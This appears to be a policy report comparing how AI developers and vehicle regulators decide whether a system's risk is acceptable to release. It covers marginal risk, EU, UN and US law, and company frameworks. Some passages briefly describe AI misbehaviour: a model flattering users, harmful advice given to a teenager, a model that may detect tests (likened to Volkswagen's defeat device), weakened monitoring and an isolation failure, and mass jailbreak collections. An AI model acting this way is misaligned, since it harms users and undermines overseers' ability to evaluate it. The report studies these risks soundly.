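OpenAI's comparison with other open models tests marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what is possible with existing technology. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* proposed assessing open models this way. One good reason to do so is that if anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding a new one does little to protect people and denies them its benefits. Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than the absolute probability of a catastrophe, for which there is hardly any data.

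It has a precedent in transport. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a European principle called GAMAB (a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good"), under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But a new transport system generally replaces an old one, whereas older open-weight models remain available after a new release, and people can use old and new models together.

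The criterion also has a cumulative flaw. Suppose the most dangerous open model available poses a risk *R*₀, and a company may publish a new one if it raises the risk by no more than δ. Each approved model then becomes part of the baseline for the next. After *n* releases, the total could be as high as

*Rₙ* = *R*₀ + *n*δ

Every release passes, but nothing limits the total increase in risk. The total grows even faster if the limit is a percentage, because the increases compound. With a limit of 5% per release, 37 successive releases (the number of model families Paskov and colleagues examined) could raise the risk to about six times its original level. The 5% is invented, and real models don't each improve on the last by a fixed amount, but the same flaw would exist with any figure.

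Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or Critical capability "even without any clear step change improvements", and said developers should consider absolute risk too. OpenAI used the High threshold to do this for gpt-oss. A fixed threshold stops the gradual increase because at some point a model fails, however similar it is to the one before.

A company can also fix the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts two baselines, the most dangerous models already available and a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023. Under the second, which is fixed, the 37 releases would have to share one allowance. Waymo's comparison with human drivers works similarly, since human driving does not get worse when a rival launches a dangerous robotaxi. A fixed baseline becomes harder to use over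 time because fewer people work without AI, so researchers have to estimate what people could have done without it.

Even for a single release, test scores can't establish that the added risk is small. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know about an existing, more dangerous model, may find it hard to switch to, or may combine two models with different strengths. A well-known company could therefore increase misuse by publishing a model no more capable than an obscure rival's. Accidents such as bad medical advice also increase with the number of users, whatever else is available. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only test scores and that ease of use could make a difference.

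### When a rival releases first

A clause in OpenAI's framework could weaken the absolute threshold as well. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires for its own models. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

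When OpenAI introduced the clause in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause's conditions make it narrower than Fortune's description suggests. OpenAI did not need the clause for gpt-oss because it had rated gpt-oss below High.

Williams and colleagues report that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models in some similar way. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also object that, in practice, a company rarely knows enough about a rival's model or safeguards to make the comparison, and has a commercial reason to think badly of both.

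Open-weight rivals remove much of that practical difficulty, since OpenAI can download their models and test them. But they also make one of the conditions very weak, because if a rival publishes a Critical model that anyone can retrain, almost any safeguard on a hosted model will be stronger. Almost the only real limit left would be the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, which is a marginal-risk judgement with the same cumulative flaw. One careless release could lower the requirements at several companies, each of which could truthfully say that it was still more careful than the company that made that release.

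### A baseline that moves every few months

The gap between open and closed models determines how soon this could matter. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier on benchmark scores, and the American model Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The research organisation Epoch AI put the average gap in general capability since January at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the wider gap in cybersecurity from the scores of GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index.

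The baseline has risen far since OpenAI reviewed gpt-oss, which could not complete any simulated network attack unaided. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. The tests are different, but a company that now compared its model only with the best open model could release one far more dangerous than gpt-oss and still pass the review.

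GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cyberattacks, went on sale on 3 September 2026. If the cyber gap stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model could match it in March or April 2027. The gap may change, and a matching index score would not prove that the open-weight model met OpenAI's definition of Critical. But if the gap holds, a marginal-risk test would do little more than delay a release, because almost any closed model could pass it after about seven months.

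The same gap gives regulators and defenders some warning. The US telecommunications agency NTIA has suggested using the abilities of leading closed models to predict what open models will soon be able to do. Officials could use those months to repair vulnerable systems or decide which abilities no company should publish. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models. If so, officials can examine hosted models, which a company can still withdraw, but have no equivalent review for open-weight models, which it cannot withdraw.

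## Risk acceptance in law: the European code and American bills

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote the acceptance criteria for their own releases and can change them. A law could limit how much risk a company may accept and let someone outside the company refuse a release. European law does both for driverless vehicles, although the manufacturer still decides more than one might expect.

### Type approval for driverless vehicles

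*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that carry people or goods without a driver in a predefined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. Before selling one, the manufacturer needs type approval, a national authority's certificate that a type of vehicle meets the rules. To get it, the manufacturer has to show that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 ties that phrase to society's moral concepts, but under the regulation, risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain.

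The definition does not specify how well the human drives. Nolte and colleagues quote it as referring to a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle, but the regulation uses those words only in a list of evidence for the manufacturer to consider when setting acceptance criteria. The difference between an average driver and a careful one could be large, since a modelled attentive driver avoided most of the collisions in Waymo's Chandler reconstructions. A car could therefore be safer than the average driver and still hit people whom a careful driver would have avoided.

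The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria and derives its test targets from them. A footnote suggests one criterion, one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour). At 25 mph that is one death in 250 million miles, about 2.7 times as safe as the American average that Kalra and Paddock used. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify the choice.

No manufacturer could show that it meets this criterion by test driving alone. By the rule of three, it would need 30 million hours of driving without a death. The EU generally allows only 1,500 registrations of a driverless vehicle type per year, and 1,500 vehicles driving day and night would take more than two years to log those hours. The authority has to decide before any are sold, so it relies mainly on the manufacturer's safety argument.

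For some situations, though, the regulation has exact event-level criteria. One concerns another vehicle cutting in. The driverless vehicle must avoid the collision if the time left before impact is at least

*t* = *v* / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here *v* is the difference in speed, β is the braking deceleration (6 m/s² if the passengers are seated and belted), ρ is the 0.1 seconds the system may take to start braking, and τ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. If the speeds differ by 60 km/h, *t* is 1.64 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. In effect, the formula defines which of these collisions a vehicle could have prevented, and a good average record does not excuse failing to prevent one of them.

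Another rule, relevant to the Cruise crash, requires the vehicle to aim to stop and reach a safe resting state after an accident. It cannot resume normal operation until its own checks or an operator confirm that it is safe. The rule might not have prevented the dragging, because the car had no fault that a self-check would have detected.

The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, examines the safety argument and carries out spot checks and tests. If it is satisfied, the residual risk legally counts as acceptable for the vehicle to enter service. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the system's lifetime, and each member state can still regulate how the vehicles operate on its roads. At Waymo, by contrast, the Safety Board both sets the targets and accepts the risk.

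The authority has more control over automated valet parking, for which it sets the pass and fail criteria. In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (March 2026), the European Commission prepared to lift the limit of 1,500 registrations for cars with this feature. These cars may drive themselves at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path. Regulators can probably be this strict because the task is narrow and a slow car in a car park can nearly always stop.

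### The new UN rules

An earlier rule covers cars whose driver must be ready to take over. *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), allowed automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. An amendment recorded in UNECE's *UN R157* (2022) raised the limit to 130 km/h. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Where no more specific rule applies, the standard is a competent and careful human driver.

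In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. The systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system and keep monitoring their vehicles after release. The rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-fail tests, according to session reports collected under UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft avoided a single performance measure.

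The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, but the 1998 agreement, which the United States, Canada and China use, has no mutual recognition. A July legal notice (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object to the rules adopted under the 1958 agreement, which fits the forum's expectation that they will take effect in January 2027.

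The United States has no equivalent approval step, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. If the United States adopts the new rules into law, a manufacturer might submit its safety case to a government authority in Germany but keep the same document in-house in California unless a regulator asked for it.

Nolte and colleagues found that Germany's rules for driverless vehicles require officials to revoke a permit if they cannot rule out a danger to life. Read literally, this requirement would ban every driverless car, and it conflicts with another clause that accepts the ordinary risk of local traffic. The British Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 avoids this problem by requiring cars to be "acceptably" safe, which means at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard allows some risk to remain and leaves the details to ministers.

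### The EU code for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk (risk of large-scale harm) if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's code of practice (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The European Commission published the code in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

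Under that chapter, a developer must write down how it will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. It divides the risk into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what the model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, the developer may use another criterion if tiers are unsuitable. It must also explain why staying within its criteria would keep the risk acceptable.

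The developer must then add a safety margin to allow for errors in its assessment. Suppose it sets a tier at 50% success on a cyberattack test, and the model scores 45%. If earlier tests have underestimated models by up to ten points, the developer should treat this model as having reached the tier. The margin should also allow for later improvements in the model and for attackers getting around the safeguards. Such a margin would have mattered for gpt-oss, which may have been close to OpenAI's High threshold.

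If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not proceed until it has reduced the risk. This rule applies to development and use as well as release, so the code could have covered a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. The developer may have to restrict a model or withdraw one it has already released. It must also assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring systemic risk, and for checking that the process works.

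Before release, the developer writes a model report that explains why the risks are acceptable, how it made the decision and what could invalidate its reasoning. It sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The public may see only a summary, and only if publishing one would help people assess or reduce the risk.

The code therefore requires much of what goes into a readiness review, but it does not require outside approval. The AI Office receives the report and can question it, whereas a vehicle authority must approve a vehicle before it goes on sale. The code also does not suggest a numerical limit comparable to 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. A developer that set its tiers too high could follow the whole procedure and still release a dangerous model, unless the AI Office challenged its justification.

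The AI Act's duties for these developers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require the developer to restrict or recall a model. GPT-6 Astra went on sale a month after these powers took effect. By early December 2026 the Commission had held the powers for only four months, too short a time to show how strictly it will interpret "acceptable".

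### "Unreasonable risk" in two American bills

California's legislature passed a bill with a more direct rule in August 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. The prohibition would also have applied to internal use, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

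Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their cost and size, when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in June 2025, in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The bill would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version follows California's later law, SB 53, and leaves out the prohibition.

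One advantage of a general prohibition over a rule that companies must follow their own policies is that a company cannot satisfy it by writing a weak policy. The prohibition also covers dangers the policy leaves out. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but under either bill the company would still have had to consider whether Mythos Preview posed an unreasonable risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. The prohibition's wording could also remain in force as models and tests changed.

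The main difficulty is deciding what counts as an "unreasonable" risk. European vehicle law does this by comparing the vehicle with a human driver. The American bills defined the harms in some detail but did not specify how probable a harm had to be for the risk to be unreasonable. A developer might think a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe was reasonable, and a court might disagree, perhaps after the catastrophe had happened and made it seem more likely than it had been. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field, so expert witnesses might not help much.

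The clause would also have made developers responsible for what other people did with their models. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and methods for anticipating misuse are immature. Developers of open-weight models would have been especially exposed, because they cannot recall a model after releasing it.

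These objections are serious but not decisive, because courts already decide whether companies have taken reasonable care, including with new products, and legislators could have asked a regulator to publish benchmarks. More basically, neither bill required anyone outside the company to approve a release. The developer would have decided whether the risk was reasonable, and the state attorney general could have challenged that decision in court. The bills thus used the car industry's standard without the human benchmark or the approval authority that make it workable in Europe.

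### What the states require instead

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use of their models. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers. It does not forbid the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

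Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind this approach in *Trust but Verify*. Legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own methods and disclose their evidence, and gives government bodies a role in verifying it. The evidence can then inform stricter laws. Singer and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step and think California will need a stronger system for evaluating models.

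New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois also passed SB 315, a law based on SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

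An annual audit could reveal that a company had ignored its own rules, which outsiders would otherwise have little chance of discovering. But in 2026 OpenAI released three successive flagship models within about five months: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. An annual auditor might examine all three release decisions too late to change any of them.

SB 53 also gives developers an incentive to keep their commitments vague. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A court could more easily recognise a broken promise to halt a release at a precise test score than a broken promise to "consider" a halt.

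### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Most company frameworks rely on capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's High and Critical levels. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes these from risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of the harm itself. A risk threshold might require that a model not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a stated number of percentage points.

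Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

A risk threshold is closer to an acceptance criterion because it concerns the harm people want to avoid. But Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to determine a release decision, and they warn that a strict limit would encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. They therefore recommend that companies first set a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

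A simplified example shows how one could lead to the other. Suppose *N* people a year try to carry out a certain kind of attack, a model raises each person's chance of success by Δ*p*, and safeguards stop a fraction *s* of those people from getting the model's help. The expected number of additional successful attacks per year is

*N* × Δ*p* × (1 − *s*)

Suppose society will accept at most 0.01 additional attacks per year, *N* is 1,000, and one attempt in 10,000 succeeds without AI. These figures are invented. Without safeguards, the largest acceptable Δ*p* is one in 100,000, so the model may not raise the success rate by more than 10% of its original value. With safeguards that stop 90% of attackers, it may double the rate. The developer can then choose a capability threshold, such as a score on a trial with volunteers, that corresponds to this increase.

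The result also depends heavily on the assumed number of attackers. If there are 10,000 instead of 1,000, the acceptable increase is ten times smaller, and the developer may have no good way to tell which figure is right. Even so, writing down the calculation would let outsiders challenge the assumption about *N*. When a company states only a capability threshold, outsiders cannot tell how much risk it was prepared to accept.

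Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds can prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. This seems right, because a company that has invested heavily in a model will find it easier to accept a risk if it has never defined how much is acceptable. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the thresholds, since this means weighing possible deaths against benefits to others. The EU code stops short of this, requiring tiers based on capability and leaving risk estimates optional.

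### Decision rules in the companies' frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve frameworks for each criterion would have scored 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practices |
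|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Risk analysis and evaluation, which includes deciding how much risk to accept, has the lowest figure in the last column. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks nobody had identified yet.

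The decision rules were also often weak. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development, and did not make clear who made the final decision or held a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

Governance seems the easiest part to improve because companies can copy practices from one another and from older industries without solving any scientific problem. For example, a company can name the person who can stop a release without having a better test for biological weapons risk.

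The scores need some caution because Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what they do. Some scoring was subjective, and it was based on whether commitments were present rather than how good they were. Waymo's published account would probably also lose marks for keeping its targets secret. Some frameworks have changed since the assessment, including Anthropic's, which scored highest.

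### Who could block a model

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stronger law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block dangerous training runs. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

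The proposal addresses two weaknesses in the state laws. Evaluators inside a company could examine a model while there was still time to change the decision, and officials would have the power to refuse. Officials could also act before training, which might prevent harm during internal tests. The proposal would still need an acceptance criterion. Without one, officials would have as much discretion as the Commerce Department did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June.

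Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The concern is reasonable, because large companies can afford evaluators and delays more easily than new competitors can. It would be weaker if the rules applied only above a high level of capability and if people outside the leading companies wrote the criteria.

On 30 November OpenAI published its own proposal, which *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises. Developers would agree on a series of thresholds and could not pass one until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, because monitoring had become harder with GPT-6 Astra. If all the leading developers followed the same rules, a careful developer would be less likely to fall behind by waiting.

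OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to determine when a model has reached a threshold. Developers can calculate it often and with little compute, but they would need to use the same texts and method to compare scores fairly. A better score is only a sign of greater capability, so it can indicate when a review is due, but reviewers would need different evidence to decide whether people can still monitor the model.

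OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass the monitoring check. According to the summary, it would also help to know who would review the evidence and who could require a pause. Amodei would let the government block a training run, whereas OpenAI's proposal could still leave developers judging themselves.

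## What the cases share and where a model differs from a vehicle

The table compares eight decisions about whether to run, release or keep using a system. The Waymo row covers the company's published procedure, and each of the other rows covers a single decision.

| Case | Criteria fixed beforehand? | Main evidence | Who decided | Conditions | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's software releases | Yes, but most targets are secret | Simulations, staged scenarios, road data | Waymo's Safety Board | Places, weather, mileage, staged rollout | Yes |
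| Cruise keeping its cars running after the October 2023 crash | None known | Overall safety record | Cruise's management | None reported | Yes, California suspended the permits |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | None for sycophancy | Prepared tests, user trials, expert testers | OpenAI staff, unnamed | None reported | Yes, in about a day |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Yes, according to OpenAI | Retraining as an attacker would, rival models | OpenAI | Licence and usage policy | No |
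| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No threshold for cyberattacks | Software flaws the model found | Anthropic | Approved partners only | Yes, by ending access |
| Resuming cyber tests before the Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | None known | Signs that the isolation was failing | OpenAI staff | Patched isolation | The test, but not the break-in |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Danger levels, but no figure for acceptable risk | Attack tests, simulated coding tasks, outside testers | OpenAI's leadership | Safeguards, extra abilities for vetted users | Yes |
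| Rejecting GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Tests, but limits unclear | Tests of scope and honesty | OpenAI | No release | Yes |

In every case, the company itself decided whether to accept the risk, and outsiders could rarely check what level of risk it considered acceptable. The worst failures involved behavior for which the company had no criterion, or none known outside the company, such as a model flattering users or a car moving off after a collision. Conditions on a release worked only while the company controlled the system.

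Refusing a release is the easiest decision to reverse. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) calls the GPT-6.1 decision a cancellation, while *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls it a delay. Either way, OpenAI could have repaired the model and reviewed it again.

So far the pattern is much the same for cars and models, but people could raise at least eight differences as objections to using a vehicle review for a model. Each might make the review unworkable, weaken one of its criteria or only make it more expensive.

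### Open-ended uses

Waymo knows that its passengers want to travel from one place to another, but a model's developer often does not know what its users want or what the finished system will be. Customers retrain the model, connect it to tools and build it into their own products. Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list these dependencies or to divide responsibility between companies whose systems are connected. A developer can therefore review a model carefully and still know little about a system built on it that later causes harm.

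Automated cars also face open-ended conditions, though. Salem and colleagues point out that these cars operate in open traffic and carry some risk even when they behave exactly as specified. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), which proposes a structure for car safety arguments, therefore asks developers to show that the risk is acceptable in known scenarios and that they have good reason to think unknown scenarios will not make it unacceptable.

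A car can do little except steer, accelerate and brake, so even an unforeseen situation will usually end in a familiar kind of harm, such as a collision or a blocked road. An unforeseen use of a model, however, can cause a kind of harm that nobody was measuring.

Developers can make a model easier to review by limiting what it can access. Reviewers cannot list everything a user might ask a coding agent to do, but they can list the files, accounts and networks it can reach. If it can change only one company's test code, the worst outcome is fairly clear. The same model with access to email and the open internet needs a much broader review.

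Open-ended use weakens one criterion, the equivalent of Waymo's high-severity assessment, in which reviewers ask whether the tests cover the dangerous situations they can foresee. The effect is greatest for a general chatbot. A review that relied entirely on a list of tested uses would not work for open-ended use.

### Users who search for failures

Some of a model's users look for its failures and are good at finding them, whereas few passengers try to find a situation in which a robotaxi will crash. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

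The formula behind the phantom-braking test target assumes that failures happen independently and at a constant average rate. Those assumptions fail when people attack a model, because an attacker keeps changing a request until one version works and may then publish it for others to copy. A failure that occurred once in a million ordinary conversations could quickly become common, even though the model had not changed.

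Car companies also face attackers, and they do not judge that risk by counting past attacks. Waymo's cybersecurity criterion is based on how difficult an attack would be and how much damage it could do. Favarò and colleagues include the probability of an attempt only when information about it is available. A model developer could set a similar target, such as requiring that a skilled team with full access to the product find no serious jailbreak within a stated number of hours.

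Such a target is useful, but it measures only one team's success. Ziosi and colleagues report that these exercises depend on the testers' skill and regularly miss failures before release. The developer would have to keep paying people to attack the model after launch, and treat a new attack method as a reason to reopen the release decision. Deliberate misuse also weakens the criterion for harmful answers, because a low rate of such answers among ordinary users is weak evidence of how often attackers would get them. The rest of the review can continue, though it would cost more.

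### No accident record to supply a human baseline

ISO 21448 lists several grounds for accepting a risk, and Betschinske and colleagues note that all of them need a benchmark. A company can base its risk limit on accident statistics, how much risk the new system removes, whether further safety measures are feasible, or the criteria used for a comparable system.

Accident statistics are the obvious baseline for a car, but similar figures are seldom available for a model. For example, nobody has counted how many times per thousand tasks human programmers delete files they were told to keep. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers instead compare a model with human performance, while others use an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. A model could pass against one of these baselines and fail against another.

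Human driving is an incomplete standard for driverless cars. Nolte and colleagues call this standard a minor weak spot in both the UN rule for automated lane keeping and the EU's driverless-vehicle regulation. They find it unclear how a manufacturer should handle concerns that go beyond net accident statistics. A car that passes a stopped school bus raises such a concern. Waymo says that no single metric or method is enough to evaluate a driverless car's safety.

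Only two of Waymo's twelve criteria, predicted collision risk and collision avoidance testing, directly compare the car with a human driver or a model of one. Frontier AI has no comparable baseline, which weakens its equivalents of those two criteria. This matters much less when checking whether staff have analysed the hazards, fixed the bugs and prepared to withdraw the system.

For ordinary work, a developer could establish a human baseline by giving professional engineers the same coding tasks, access and instructions as the model, and counting how often they exceed their authority. This would be slow and expensive, but Waymo also had to build its baseline, a model of an attentive driver. Mass-casualty attacks, however, are too rare to provide a useful rate, and researchers cannot ethically stage them, so reviewers have to set a limit without knowing how it compares with accepted human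 behaviour.

### One flaw in every copy

Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026, all with the same software fault, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). A fault in one version of a popular AI model likewise reaches everyone who uses that version.

A fault shared by many systems can make the worst outcome much larger without changing the average number of failures. Suppose 1,000 systems each have an independent 1% chance of failing on a certain day. About 10 will fail, and almost never more than 20. Now suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that a shared fault makes them all fail that day. The average is still 10, but usually none fail and occasionally all 1,000 do. If a company has seen no failures for months, its systems may have no shared fault, or they may not yet have met the situation that triggers it.

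One update can repair every copy of a system, which is an advantage over human drivers, who have to learn separately. But the update has to work, and Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that regulators are still asking whether Waymo's fix worked.

Copies of a model can also influence one another. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, says that testing AI agents one at a time cannot always predict how they will behave together, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. A developer that plans to have hundreds of agents work together therefore has to test them in a group of that size.

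This difference mainly adds work for the developer, who needs group tests, a staged rollout and a quick way to restore the previous version. Vehicle fleets already need the last two.

### Harm without a clear ceiling

A robotaxi crash might kill several people. A fault or attack that affected a whole fleet could kill many more, but the number of cars and of people near them would still limit the harm. Nobody can set a comparable limit on the harm from a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

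Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* why existential catastrophe is difficult for an ordinary risk assessment to handle. If the severity of such a catastrophe appears infinite, even a negligible probability makes the total risk infinite, and no release could pass.

They suggest that British safety law eases the problem by requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". The person responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But this principle works only once somebody has put a finite value on the harm. Suppose a safeguard costs *C* and lowers the probability of a harm of severity *S* by Δ*p*. The expected benefit is Δ*p* × *S*, and the company is allowed to stop when *C* is far larger than that. If *S* is infinite, every safeguard has infinite expected benefit, and the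 company is never allowed to stop.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) avoids that calculation in an illustrative example by fixing the severity and limiting the probability. In the example, a release is unacceptable if its chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is 10⁻⁷ per year or more. The criterion is clear, but it treats 1,000 deaths and a billion alike unless the developer adds stricter limits for larger disasters. No developer could verify it from experience, because by the rule of three that would take 30 million years of service without such an event.

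Capping use also reduces risk less for a model than for a car. Waymo's expected harm grows roughly with mileage, but a single task for one user might be enough for a model to cause serious harm.

Without a ceiling on the harm a model could cause, reviewers cannot add up its expected harm and compare the total with a limit. Waymo's review does not depend on such a total, and a model review need not either. Reviewers can still ask whether the model has the dangerous ability and, if it does, whether the safeguards would stop someone from using it. Buhl and colleagues assume a system is unsafe until there are convincing arguments that it is safe. Under that rule, reviewers would refuse the release if they could not establish either that the model lacks the ability or that the safeguards would prevent its use.

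### Harms that nobody reports

A collision leaves damage and often a police report or an insurance claim. The harm from a model can be much harder to notice. Someone who follows a model's bad financial advice may blame the market for their losses, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that a model ranked the applications.

Some harms also build up gradually. Ziosi and colleagues describe the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. ChatGPT had given him harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times across many separate chats over a period of months. A test that grades one answer at a time is poorly suited to finding such a pattern.

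Ziosi and colleagues note that the main databases of AI incidents do not work well together and rely on voluntary reports, whereas American robotaxi companies must report crashes to NHTSA. A low count of AI incidents may therefore mean only that few of them were reported.

Developers of hosted models who keep records of conversations have a source of evidence that the police never had for human drivers. They can search a sample for signs of dependence, bad medical advice or repeated discussion of self-harm. But the records seldom show what the user did next. To learn that, researchers have to follow up with consenting users and compare them with similar people who used the model less or not at all.

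Unreported harm weakens an AI review's equivalent of Waymo's field safety criterion. This affects the whole review, because monitoring after release is supposed to correct bad predictions made before it. A developer can pay for follow-up studies to find some of the unreported harm, but the results may arrive after the developer has replaced the model.

### Models that recognise a test

Car regulators have already dealt with a product that behaved differently when tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position and speed. The software ran the full emissions controls during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the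 discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

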